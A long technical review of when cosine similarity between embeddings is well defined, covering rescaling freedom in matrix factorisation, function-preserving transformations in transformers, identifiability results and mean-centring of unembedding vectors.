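Steck and colleagues simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items to see what happens with fewer columns than items. They knew of no good metric for semantic similarity, so they used artificial data in which they knew which items belonged together. They assigned each item at random to one of five clusters and gave it a baseline popularity from a power law, so a few items were far more popular than the rest. Each user had random preferences among the clusters, and the chance of choosing an item depended on the user's preference for its cluster and the item's popularity.

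They then trained models with k = 50 under both objectives and drew five heatmaps of item-item similarity. One showed the true clusters, three showed cosines from a single product-penalty solution under different rescalings, and the last showed cosines from the model with separate penalties. They describe the cosines as vastly different, although they left out extreme rescalings such as making the weakest patterns the largest.

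The comparison among the three rescalings is the convincing one because those models make identical predictions. The heatmap for the separate penalties comes from a different model, trained with λ = 100 instead of 10,000, so its predictions could also differ. Steck and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye and did not score how well each recovered the clusters. They sorted the rows and columns by true cluster, which isn't possible with real data whose clusters are unknown.

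Carrington and colleagues measured the Spearman correlation between the cosines of word embeddings and people's similarity ratings for the word pairs in WordSim-353 and SimLex-999. For 300-coordinate GloVe vectors, they tried 1,000 random rescalings of the coordinates. The correlations varied widely, but those for the original vectors were near the top of the range.

That result slightly weakens the practical side of the argument. If training set the scale arbitrarily, the original vectors should have ranked somewhere in the middle. However, the comparison favours the original vectors, because some random factors were close to zero and nearly erased whole coordinates.

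Carrington and colleagues also searched for the rescaling that agreed best with the ratings. On WordSim-353, this raised the correlation from 0.601 to 0.679 for GloVe and from 0.700 to 0.797 for word2vec. Part of that gain is surely overfitting, since they adjusted 300 numbers to fit 353 pairs and scored the result on the same pairs. They say cross-validation would be necessary before anyone used such vectors. Even so, differences this large could change which of two embedding methods looks better in a published comparison.

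### Why separate penalties give unique cosines

The argument fails for the separate penalties because rescaling changes them. The small case shows this once it has a second user at (2, −1), whose predicted scores are 1 for P and 3 for Q. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared coordinates of all users and items, which is 14 in the original version, 22.9 with the items' first coordinate tripled and 28.2 with the second tripled.

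The lowest possible sum of squares for these predictions is 12, reached when the items are (√2, 1) and (√2, −1) and the two users have the same coordinates as the items. In each coordinate, the users' squares add up to the same total as the items' squares. Only rotating all the users and items together keeps the sum at 12, and rotation doesn't change cosines, so the cosine of P and Q must be 1/3.

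The general solution, which Zheng, Ding and Nie (2018) derived in *Regularized Singular Value Decomposition and Application to Recommender System*, is

A = V_k · diag( √((σᵢ − λ)₊) / σᵢ ), B = V_k · diag( √((σᵢ − λ)₊) ).

Here (σᵢ − λ)₊ means σᵢ − λ if that is positive and zero otherwise. The user embeddings XA equal U_k · diag(√((σᵢ − λ)₊)), so both sides have the same diagonal matrix and no D is left to choose. (Zheng and colleagues' theorem omits this matrix from the user side, but their formula for computing one side from the other puts it back.)

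The product penalty seems to give better recommendations than the separate penalties, even though only the separate penalties give well-defined cosines. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Regularization Landscape for the Linear Recommendation Models*, compared the separate penalties with a version of the product penalty that weights each pattern separately, which leaves D just as free. Their accuracy score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items appear near the top of the first 100 recommendations. The weighted product penalty scored 0.408 against 0.392 for the separate penalties on a large film dataset, 0.380 against 0.365 on Netflix data and 0.301 against 0.279 on music data. An engineer who cares only about recommendations therefore has a reason to pick the product penalty.

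### Unique is not the same as right

Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique cosines from the separate penalties capture meaning well. There are good reasons to doubt that they do so automatically. Take the four scores in the small case as the training data, so that X has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) and singular values 4 and 2. With separate penalties, the cosine of P and Q works out as

cos(P, Q) = 1 / (3 − λ) for 0 < λ < 2.

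The cosine similarity is close to 1/3 when λ is tiny, 1/2 when λ is 1, and 1 once λ reaches 2, because the second coordinate has then shrunk to zero. Each λ gives only one similarity. But people usually tune λ to improve predictions, and the best λ for predictions may not give sensible similarities.

Two models can make the same predictions and each have unique cosines, but those cosines can differ between the models. Li and colleagues solve two objectives that give each coordinate m its own penalty weight wₘ. The first applies wₘ to the squared coordinates of both users and items. The second applies wₘ² to the squared item coordinates and a weight of 1 to the squared user coordinates. Both objectives have the same best predictions, but the item coordinates in the second solution are those of the first divided by √wₘ. This is the kind of rescaling that Steck and colleagues describe. For the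 data above and weights of 0.5 and 1, the cosine of P and Q is 0.56 under one objective and 0.75 under the other.

One way to remove this freedom from word embeddings is to require the word vectors V, with one column per word, to satisfy VVᵀ = I, which leaves only rotations. When Carrington and colleagues imposed this constraint, GloVe's correlation with human ratings on WordSim-353 rose from 0.601 to 0.641, while word2vec's fell from 0.700 to 0.645. Both improved slightly on SimLex-999. The constraint makes the cosines reproducible, but its effect on their quality has to be tested each time.

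### The proposed remedies

Steck and colleagues suggest computing similarities from the predictions, XABᵀ, which are a smoothed version of the data and don't depend on D. Each user's row can serve as that user's vector, and each item's column as that item's vector. The columns for P and Q are (3, 1) and (1, 3), with a cosine of 0.6 in every version of the example. *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* uses a similar idea to compare two whole sets of embeddings, by measuring how far apart their predicted co-occurrence probabilities are.

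This remedy addresses the problem directly and should work for most plots of matrix-factorisation embeddings. But computing the predictions requires both the user vectors and the item vectors, so someone who has downloaded only the item vectors can't use it. The similarities also depend on which users are in the table. If most of them are teenagers, two films will appear similar when teenagers rate them similarly.

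Another suggestion is to reduce the effect of popularity before or during training, for instance by standardising the columns of X. Word2vec does something similar by drawing its negative examples at random in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, which narrows the gap between common and rare words. These steps may well improve the similarities, but any D is still allowed as long as the objective depends only on ABᵀ.

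Steck and colleagues mention that choosing D = diag(√(1/σᵢ)), which fixes D by convention, brings the product-penalty solution into a similar form to the separate-penalty one, for anyone who believes that the separate penalties give useful cosines. They also propose training the model on cosine similarity from the start, an option that Bouhsine's reply largely defends.

### Does training on the unit sphere remove the freedom?

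Bouhsine, writing in February 2026, accepts the algebra but rejects the general warning about cosine similarity, attributing the problem to training with one geometry and measuring with another. If training keeps every item vector at length one, rescaling the coordinates will normally change some of those lengths, so D can no longer be chosen freely.

Normalising after training doesn't achieve this, as Bouhsine stresses. It leaves every cosine exactly as it was, including whatever D contributed to it.

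The formal claim is Proposition 8 of the reply. It states that if all the items have length one, then any D with positive entries, other than the identity, moves at least one item off the sphere. The proof starts correctly. If item j keeps its length after the rescaling, then

Σₘ (1/dₘ² − 1) · bⱼₘ² = 0.

Bouhsine concludes from this that every item must have a zero in each coordinate where dₘ differs from 1. This doesn't follow, because positive terms in some coordinates can cancel negative terms in others.

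The proposition itself is false as stated, as four items at (±1, ±1)/√2 show. Scaling their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second coordinates by √0.5 keeps every item's squared length at 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and applying the inverse scaling to the users keeps all the predictions the same. But the cosine between (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 changes from 0 to 0.5. The items span the plane, so they aren't the degenerate case that the proof sets aside.

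The claim becomes true if we also require that the items' vectors of squared coordinates span the whole k-dimensional space. The equation above then forces every dₘ to be 1. If the vectors don't span the space, some other D always works. In the counterexample, all four items have the same squared coordinates, (0.5, 0.5), which span only a line. Adding one item at (0.6, 0.8) would fix D. With many more items than coordinates, the condition will nearly always hold, but it fails for binary codes, in which every coordinate is either 1/√k or −1/√k.

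A bigger gap is that the proposition covers only diagonal D, while the product-penalty objective allows any invertible matrix M. The items keep length one if bᵀMMᵀb = 1 for every item vector b, so there is one equation per item. The matrix MMᵀ is symmetric, so it has k(k + 1)/2 free entries. With k = 50 there are 1,275 free entries, but only 1,000 equations, because Steck and colleagues' simulation has 1,000 items. Even if training had kept every item at length one, a family of transformations could therefore still have changed some cosines without affecting the predictions.

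Constraining the users as well would help a lot, because each user adds another equation and the simulation has 20,000 users. Many modern methods normalise both sides. Bouhsine's examples include SimCLR, which learns by matching altered copies of the same image, and CLIP, which matches images with captions. For such models the conclusion is probably right in practice, though the proof doesn't establish it.

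Bouhsine makes another error that matters for plotting items. To illustrate the freedom to rescale, the reply applies the same D to two item vectors and wrongly states that their dot product stays the same. Multiplying the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5 changes the dot product of (1, 1) and (1, −1) from 0 to 3.75. Predictions stay the same because the user vector is scaled by the inverse of D. The reply also recommends the dot product as a measure that rescaling can't affect, which is true between a user and an item but not between two items.

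### Matching the measure to the training objective

Bouhsine draws a broader lesson, the Alignment Principle, that a measure should match the objective that produced the vectors. As printed, the principle says that a measure gives meaningful comparisons if and only if the objective is invariant to, or rules out, the changes that alter the measure. But an objective that is invariant to such changes is what makes the comparisons arbitrary. The surrounding argument instead supports the rule that any change to the vectors that leaves the objective unchanged should also leave the measure unchanged.

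The principle is sound and useful in that form. Under the product penalty, rescaling leaves the objective unchanged but changes the cosines, so cosine similarity does not satisfy the principle. Under the separate penalties, only rotations leave the objective unchanged, and these preserve both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, so both measures satisfy it. One of Bouhsine's warnings is therefore too broad, because it lists classic matrix factorisation in general among the unsafe cases.

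Passing the test isn't enough to make a comparison meaningful, so the "if" half of the principle is too strong. The cosine of 1/(3 − λ) passes for every λ between 0 and 2, and those cosines can't all be the right similarity. Cosine similarity is easier to justify when training directly scores the kind of pair that the researcher wants to compare. SimCLR's training compares images with images by cosine similarity, so the cosine of two images is close to what training optimised. CLIP's training compares images with captions but never directly scores two captions, so the cosine of two captions has roughly the same problem as the cosine of two items in a recommender.

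A researcher who can't retrain the model can still choose a measure that the free changes don't affect. One option is to whiten the vectors before taking cosines. Cain treats whitening as a way to fix the scale for hidden layers, where a linear output layer leaves the same freedom. Whitening removes the arbitrariness from the cosines, but it may also remove the structure the plot was meant to show. In the full-rank case, whitening the items without centring them makes every item similar only to itself.

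## Whether the argument carries over to neural networks and transformers

Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have the same problem as linear models, or a worse one, because each layer may have its own regularisation and so its own scale. They didn't test this. Whether they are right depends on which part of the network the vectors come from.

A function-preserving transformation is a change to the embeddings that leaves every model output the same when other weights are changed to match. Some papers call this gauge freedom. Matrix factorisation with the product penalty and some parts of a transformer allow any invertible linear map. The residual stream allows little more than rotations (here including reflections), which preserve both cosine similarity and Euclidean distance.

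### A hidden layer before a linear readout

Suppose a network's last step multiplies a hidden state h by a weight matrix W. For any invertible matrix D,

(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh.

Replacing h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ therefore changes no output. But it can change both the cosine similarities and the Euclidean distances between embeddings, because D can stretch some directions more than others.

Cain measured the effect of such maps on two small trained networks. One was a two-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, and the other was a convolutional network that sorts small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes with 68% test accuracy. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two hidden states changed by 0.133 on average for the digits and by 0.050 for the photographs.

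Cain also compared each point's ten nearest neighbours before and after, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of neighbours that both lists share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.72 for both networks. Two lists of ten that share s points contain 20 − s different points between them, so the index is s/(20 − s), and a value of 0.72 gives s ≈ 8.4. About 1.6 of the ten neighbours, or 16%, are therefore new. Cain says that roughly 28% changed, but that is the share of the combined list that appears in only one of the two lists.

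The size of the effect depends on how unevenly D stretches the space. D's condition number is its largest stretch divided by its smallest, so a rotation has a condition number of 1 and changes no cosines. With a condition number of 20, the photographs' cosines changed by about 0.08 on average and the Jaccard index fell to 0.63, so about 23% of the neighbours were new. The single nearest neighbour changed for 37% of the points. Whitening can distort the space more. The variances of the digit network's hidden states ranged from 0.015 to 36.6 across directions, so whitening them requires a map with a condition number of about 49.

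These numbers show how much neighbourhoods can change, but not how much they would change between two training runs, because Cain chose the maps. The algebra guarantees that the predictions stay the same, but the transformed network may not count as the same network. If h comes out of a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, none of its coordinates are negative, but those of Dh may be. A ReLU layer can't output negative coordinates whatever its weights, so the transformed network would need an extra linear layer. It would compute the same function, but training the original architecture could not have produced it.

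### Units and attention heads

Even without extra layers, different weights can give the same outputs. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the outputs the same. Swapping two units along with all their connections also leaves the outputs the same. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) lists both kinds of symmetry for transformers with ReLU layers.

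Swapping units only reorders the coordinates, so cosine similarity and Euclidean distance stay the same. Scaling each unit by its own factor can change both. This is the same column rescaling as in matrix factorisation, except that the factors must be positive. That restriction makes no difference to cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the factors' signs. The original argument therefore applies to plots of ReLU activations.

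Many recent language models use gated units (SwiGLU) instead, where each unit multiplies a non-linear gate by a linear value. Scaling the gate would change the function. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that multiplying the linear value by a constant and dividing the outgoing weight by the same constant leaves the function unchanged, so these activations have the same problem.

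An attention head decides how much one position in the text should draw on another by taking the dot product of a query vector q and a key vector k. For any invertible matrix M,

(Mq)ᵀ(M⁻ᵀk) = qᵀk,

where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes this freedom and a similar one for the value vectors, which carry the information that the head moves. Two queries are thus in the same position as two items in a recommender. Only the dot product between a query and a key stays fixed.

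Many models encode position by rotating pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys, a method called rotary position embedding. M must then commute with those rotations, which rules out most maps. *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes that scaling all of a head's queries by one number is still allowed. Each rotated pair can also be scaled by its own number, because rotating and scaling a pair gives the same result in either order. Scaling the pairs by different numbers can change the cosine between two queries.

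### The residual stream

The residual stream is much more rigid, because each layer reads only a normalised copy of it. In most recent language models the normalisation is RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, a fixed multiple of its norm. A rotation Q doesn't change the norm, so

RMSNorm(Qx) = Q · RMSNorm(x).

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove that one can rotate a transformer's whole residual stream without changing its outputs. This involves applying the rotation to the token embeddings and every layer's output weights, and its inverse to every layer's input weights and the unembedding, so that each layer receives the same input as before. *ARO* (2026) stresses that the same rotation has to apply throughout the network, because all the layers add to the same running vector.

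RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain, and this scaling doesn't commute with rotation. Multiplying the gains into the next layer's input weights before rotating solves this, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes. It doesn't change the vectors in the residual stream.

The layers cannot undo a general invertible map M, because RMSNorm divides by the norm. They could undo M only if M multiplied the norm of every hidden state by the same factor. This gives one equation per hidden state for the entries of the symmetric matrix MᵀM. With 4,096 coordinates, that matrix has about 8.4 million free entries, but a language model can produce far more hidden states than that, so in practice only rotations and common scaling remain. Neither changes cosines or the order of Euclidean distances. The layers cannot undo common scaling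 quite exactly, because software adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

Steck and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't apply to these models' residual-stream vectors, the hidden states that interpretability researchers most often plot. Cosines between these vectors can still mislead for other reasons, such as when the vectors aren't centred on the origin. Rotating the vectors can change coordinate-rank similarity and distances after standardisation, so those measures depend on the axes that training happened to produce.

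GPT-2 and many older models use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of each vector's coordinates from that vector. This treats the direction of the all-ones vector differently from the others, so a general rotation no longer commutes with the normalisation. Ashkboos and colleagues solve this by moving the subtraction into the preceding weights, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

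LayerNorm also creates a freedom. If every layer reads the residual stream through LayerNorm, adding the same number to every coordinate of a hidden state does not change the model's outputs. For example, the vectors (2, −1, −1) and (−1, 2, −1) have a cosine of −0.5. Adding 3 to every coordinate raises the cosine to 0.73, but LayerNorm maps each shifted vector to the same result as the original. The number added can differ from token to token, so Euclidean distances can change too. Subtracting each vector's own average before measuring similarity removes this freedom. This differs from centring, which subtracts the same mean vector from every hidden state.

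### The final state and the unembedding vectors

Write h for the final normalised hidden state and u for a token's unembedding vector. As with queries and keys, replacing h with Mh and every u with M⁻ᵀu preserves all the next-token scores, for any invertible M. Considering only the scores, then, neither cosine similarity nor Euclidean distance is fixed. (The next-token probabilities also stay the same if one vector is added to every u, a freedom that belongs with centring.)

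A standard transformer has no layer that could apply a general M at this point, but its final gains can apply a diagonal one. Doubling a gain and halving the matching coordinate of every unembedding vector leaves all the scores the same. This is the same rescaling as in matrix factorisation, and it matters in practice because some researchers multiply the gains into the unembedding vectors before analysing them and others don't.

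Multiplying the gains into the unembedding vectors is better for this purpose, because the product of a gain and an unembedding coordinate doesn't depend on how the model splits it between the two. The resulting vectors multiply a plain normalised hidden state, so apart from the shared shift, the only freedom left is to rotate them together with the residual stream.

| Vectors | Function-preserving transformations | Cosine similarity | Euclidean neighbourhoods |
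|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer before a linear readout | any invertible map, if an extra linear layer is allowed | may change | may change |
| ReLU units | reordering; a positive factor per coordinate | may change | may change |
| SwiGLU units | reordering; a non-zero factor per coordinate | may change | may change |
| Queries, or keys, of one head | any invertible map; fewer with rotary position embedding | may change | may change |
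| Values of one head | any invertible map | may change | may change |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | rotations; common scaling | same | same |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm | one number added to all coordinates of a vector; once that is removed, as for RMSNorm | may change | may change |
| Final state and unembedding vectors, considering only the scores | any invertible map | may change | may change |
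| Unembedding vectors with the RMSNorm gains multiplied in | rotations; a shared shift | may change | same |

### What the outputs determine

The table starts from known transformations. Identifiability theory works in the other direction, by asking how much two models must have in common if all their outputs agree. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answer this for the last layer of any model that turns dot products into probabilities, which includes language models such as GPT-2. Suppose two models give the same probabilities for every input x. The ratio of the probabilities of tokens a and b must then match too, and taking logarithms gives

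(uₐ − u_b)ᵀ h(x) = (u′ₐ − u′_b)ᵀ h′(x),

where the dashes mark the second model. Each pair of tokens provides one such equation. If the vectors have d coordinates, d suitable pairs determine h′(x) completely, and the solution has the form h′(x) = A h(x) with the same invertible matrix A for every input.

The proof requires the differences between unembedding vectors to span the whole space in both models. This seems a mild requirement for a language model, which has many more tokens than coordinates.

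The theorem rules out any difference more complicated than an invertible linear map, which keeps straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. If the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it is also parallel in the other. A circle of months would at worst become an ellipse with the months in the same order. But A can be any invertible matrix, so the outputs alone don't determine angles, distances or nearest neighbours.

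Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, drop the spanning condition and allow the two models' vectors to have different numbers of coordinates. Then only the parts of the vectors that affect the dot products have to be related by a linear map. The other parts can differ in any way, even non-linearly. If those other parts were large, a PCA plot would mostly show them.

Published PCA plots nevertheless often show clear parallel structure. Marconato and colleagues conclude that the irrelevant parts must be small in those models, and suggest that the training algorithm or the architecture may favour such solutions. They don't identify the cause, but their observation is some evidence that trained models reach only a small part of the range of solutions the theory allows.

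Identifiability also assumes that the two models' outputs agree exactly, which never quite happens with separately trained models. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that near agreement doesn't guarantee similar representations. They build pairs of models with very long unembedding vectors, so that both models put almost all the probability on the same token. The remaining probabilities contribute little to the difference in outputs, but the identifiability proof uses their ratios to determine the vectors.

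As the length of the unembedding vectors rose from 3 to 18, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' output distributions (0 if they are identical) fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The hidden states stayed almost unrelated, with a canonical correlation of about 0.001. Canonical correlation measures how closely two sets of vectors match after the best linear alignment, and is 1 if one set is a linear transformation of the other. These examples are artificial, but confident predictions are common in language, where often only a few next tokens are plausible.

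### The reply from training

In practice, nobody applies these transformations. Training produces a single set of weights, which fixes the angle between any two vectors in that model. This is enough to support a claim such as "in this model, the vector for March is closer to April's than to October's". It isn't enough to support the claim that the model treats March and April alike, if a model with identical outputs could place March closer to October than to April. Angles would still be informative about more than one model if training reliably produced the same angles, so it matters how training selects among weights that give identical outputs.

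Weight decay removes much of the freedom. Take a ReLU unit whose incoming weights have norm a and whose outgoing weights have norm b. Scaling the unit by c makes the weight-decay penalty

c²a² + b²/c²,

which is smallest when the two norms are equal. If a = 4 and b = 1, the penalty is 17, but with c = 1/2 both norms become 2 and the penalty falls to 8. Only one positive c achieves this minimum. By similar reasoning, weight decay on a head's query and key weights leaves only rotations, at least without rotary position embedding, just as separate penalties do for users and items.

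Even without weight decay, gradient descent doesn't affect equivalent versions in the same way. Because scaling a ReLU unit doesn't change the loss, very small gradient steps change a² and b² by equal amounts, so a² − b² stays constant. If both sets of weights start out small, their norms end up nearly equal. *Same Function, Different Gradients* notes that the gradients of queries and keys also scale in opposite directions. If a head's queries are ten times as large and its keys a tenth as large, one step of plain gradient descent on the query weights changes the attention scores only a hundredth as much. Two models with identical outputs can therefore learn differently from the next step on.

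So training does settle the scale, but the result depends partly on the starting weights and the optimiser. Adam, the optimiser used for many language models, rescales each weight's gradient separately, so a² − b² no longer has to stay constant. Weight decay doesn't always fix the scale either. Many training recipes exempt the gains from it, and then making the final gains larger and the unembedding vectors smaller always lowers the penalty, so no scale minimises it. This is another reason to multiply the gains into the unembedding vectors before comparing them.

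The best test is to train a model several times and see whether the neighbours stay the same. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were much more alike across models than earlier layers were. In a separate image experiment, larger networks and more training data made the learned vectors more alike. But they measured likeness with a form of canonical correlation, which ignores differences that a linear map can remove, so a high score doesn't show that the angles or neighbours agreed.

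Nielsen and colleagues retrained a CIFAR-10 image classifier with two-dimensional embeddings, which they could plot without a projection. The clusters for trucks and automobiles were consistently neighbours. But the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one run and between automobiles and horses in another, although the test losses were almost the same (1.19 and 1.18). The canonical correlation between these two runs was 0.55. A reader who saw only one plot might have concluded that the model represents trucks as similar to ships, or to horses.

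This example probably exaggerates the problem for large models, since ten classes have little room in two dimensions. The two classifiers also had quite different output distributions despite their similar losses, with a divergence of about 1.1. In a simpler task with artificial data, Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar vectors. Their theory covers only the last layer, and they describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. The architecture guarantees that rewriting the same model won't change the neighbours in a plot of hidden states from the middle of a transformer, but there is no comparable guarantee for retraining the model.

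## Centring: subtracting the mean vector

Cosine similarity measures angles at the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero. If a cloud of embeddings lies far from the origin, all its vectors point roughly the same way and all their cosines are high. Centring shifts the whole cloud so that its mean lies at the origin. For n embeddings x₁ to xₙ, the mean vector is

m = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n,

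and centring replaces each xᵢ with xᵢ − m.

### What changes and what stays the same

Centring leaves Euclidean distances unchanged because the mean cancels: (x − m) − (y − m) = x − y. It therefore normally makes no difference to PCA or standard t-SNE. The step from one embedding to another, such as from "easy" to "easiest", also stays the same. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that claims about constant steps between words therefore still hold after any shift.

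Centring changes the dot product to x · y − m · x − m · y + ‖m‖² and also changes the norms, so it can change the cosine of every pair. The mean of the six example points is (10, 0), so centring subtracts 10 from each first coordinate and moves A to (0, 2).

| Compared with A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred coordinates | (1, 2) | (5, 3) | (0, 5) | (−4, −5) | (−2, −7) |
| Cosine before centring | 0.9998 | 1 | 0.965 | 0.628 | 0.609 |
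| Cosine after centring | 0.894 | 0.514 | 1 | −0.781 | −0.962 |
| Euclidean distance, before and after | 1.00 | 5.10 | 3.00 | 8.06 | 9.22 |

Centring changes A's nearest neighbour by cosine from C to D, because C lies in the same direction as A from the origin, while D lies in the same direction as A from the mean. Which neighbour is more informative depends on whether the origin or the mean is the better reference point.

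Centring removes a shift that all the vectors share only if it comes before unit-normalising, because normalising divides the shift by a different number for each vector. Normalising first would make A and C identical, and subtracting a mean afterwards couldn't separate them. Centring first gives them a cosine of 0.514.

### How a shared component raises every cosine

Any embedding can be written as the mean plus a remainder of its own. If the remainders point in unrelated directions, the average cosine of random pairs is roughly

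‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + s²),

where s² is the average squared length of the remainders. A mean twice as long as a typical remainder gives an average cosine of about 0.8, and one ten times as long gives about 0.99.

Cosines this close together make a heatmap almost uniform and a fixed threshold such as 0.8 useless, but the order of the neighbours can still be informative. Adding 100 to the first coordinate of all six points pushes every cosine above 0.99, and A's neighbours from nearest to farthest become B, C, D, E and F, which is their order by second coordinate alone. As the mean grows, ranking by cosine approaches ranking by Euclidean distance computed without the component along the mean. Cosines after centring don't change when every point shifts by the same amount, so D would still be A's nearest neighbour by that measure.

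Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity of random pairs from each similarity score. This lowers every cosine by the same amount, so it can't change any point's nearest neighbours. The six points have an average cosine of 0.76, for example, and subtracting that from each cosine would leave C as A's nearest neighbour. Subtracting the mean vector from each vector, however, can reorder the neighbours.

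### Measurements from 2019 to 2026

Ethayarajh used sentences from similarity benchmarks in which the same words occur in several contexts. For each layer of ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, Ethayarajh averaged the cosine similarity between random pairs from about 1,000 randomly chosen word occurrences. The average was clearly above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer. It generally rose towards the later layers, although it was much higher in BERT's second-to-last layer than in its last.

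The same study shows that a raw cosine can mislead. In GPT-2, the words of a sentence had high cosines with that sentence's mean vector, but random words scored about as high, so the adjusted similarity was close to 0 in most layers. The high raw cosines were therefore not evidence that words in the same sentence cluster together. In BERT, the adjusted similarity was above 0.20 in nearly all layers.

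Newer measurements vary widely. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) reports the random-pair average for 19 models on texts from seven datasets. The table shows eight of the models.

| Model | How it represents a text | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | mean over tokens | 0.996 |
| RoBERTa-base | mean over tokens | 0.954 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | last token | 0.753 |
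| Qwen2.5-7B | last token | 0.572 |
| Mistral-7B | last token | 0.466 |
| E5-large | mean over tokens | 0.696 |
| BGE-large | a special summary token | 0.308 |
| all-mpnet-base | mean over tokens | 0.016 |

The newest models in the study date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for later ones. The comparison between GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 is also not quite fair. Averaging over tokens cancels much of what is specific to each token but keeps what the tokens share, which raises the cosines. Even so, random texts in the newer base models have cosines far above zero.

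Ethayarajh suggested that high cosines might be inherent to making vectors depend on context. all-mpnet-base counts against this, since it is a transformer whose vectors depend on context and its average cosine is almost zero. Its training rewarded high cosines for matching sentences and low ones for others, which probably explains part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because E5-large had similar training and averages 0.696.

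E5-large also shows that a high average cosine doesn't necessarily make cosine similarity a poor measure. Parupudi compared cosine with 18 other measures on human-labelled sentence pairs for ten models, including E5-large. The best alternative improved the rank correlation with the labels by only 0.001 on average. The alternatives didn't include cosine after centring, so this doesn't test centring directly, but it fits the algebra above, in which a shared component can bring the cosines closer together without much changing their order.

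### The softmax argument for unembedding vectors

For unembedding vectors, centring does more than make the numbers easier to read. If u₁, u₂, … are the unembedding vectors and h is the final hidden state, the model's probability for token i is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ · h).

This function is known as the softmax. Adding one vector c to every unembedding vector changes each score to

(uᵢ + c) · h = uᵢ · h + c · h.

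The extra term c · h is the same for every token, so it multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(c · h). This factor cancels, and every probability stays the same.

Adding the same vector c to every unembedding vector leaves the model's predicted probabilities unchanged for every hidden state, but it can change the cosines almost completely. Suppose two tokens have the unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. If c is (10, 10), the vectors become (11, 10) and (10, 11), whose cosine is 0.995. A large enough c could bring every cosine in the vocabulary close to 1.

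Yao and colleagues count a quantity as a property of the model only if it stays the same under every function-preserving transformation. Raw cosines between unembedding vectors and the norms of those vectors both fail this test. Centring exactly removes any vector c added to every unembedding vector, because c becomes part of the mean. If the RMSNorm gains are multiplied into the unembedding vectors, the only function-preserving transformation left after centring is rotation, which preserves cosines.

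Nobody can recover the shift from the model's outputs either. Commercial interfaces typically return log-probabilities, and *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that these can be used to recover only the scores minus their average.

Some researchers already remove the shift routinely. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts a constant vector from every unembedding vector before taking any dot products. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, centres the unembedding vectors by default, as *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) notes. Two people could therefore compute different cosines for the same model if only one of them loaded it through this library.

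Some models use one table for both token embeddings and unembedding vectors. Shifting that table would also change the model's inputs, so the cancellation holds only if the shift is applied to a separate copy used at the output. The cancellation also fails for Gemma 2, which replaces each score s with 30 · tanh(s/30) before the softmax, because a constant added to every score before the tanh does not shift all the results equally.

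The argument also doesn't apply to hidden states. Adding c to the final hidden state adds uᵢ · c to the score of token i, which differs from token to token and so changes the predictions. Earlier in the network, RMSNorm depends on each hidden state's norm, so the position of the origin matters there too. Centring hidden states may still be sensible, but the purpose of the plot has to justify it.

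### Why training moves the mean

If c doesn't affect the predictions, one might expect training to leave it near zero. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) shows that plain gradient descent would at least keep the mean where it started. A training step moves the correct token's vector towards h and every other token's vector away from h, in proportion to its predicted probability. These movements add up to zero, so the mean doesn't change.

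The Adam optimiser scales each token's movement according to the size of its past gradients. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam enlarges their movements more. The movements then no longer cancel out, and the mean drifts away from the origin.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained models of 125 to 760 million parameters with Adam and with Coupled Adam, a variant that scales all tokens' updates equally. The mean vector's length was 63% to 82% of the average embedding length with Adam and 1% to 3% with Coupled Adam. The correlation between raw cosines and human ratings of word pairs, averaged over four benchmarks, was 0.03 to 0.16 with Adam and 0.55 to 0.58 with Coupled Adam. The two optimisers' test losses never differed by more than 0.06.

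Models that predict text about equally well can thus have very different cosines. But the change in the mean may not explain all of the improvement, because Coupled Adam changed other properties too. Longer vectors tended to belong to rarer tokens with Adam, but to more frequent tokens with Coupled Adam. Centring the vectors of a model trained with Adam might therefore recover only part of the gain.

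*Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) centres the unembedding vectors after every training step and proves that this leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradients unchanged. Centring still helped in practice, because some runs with high learning rates became unstable without it.

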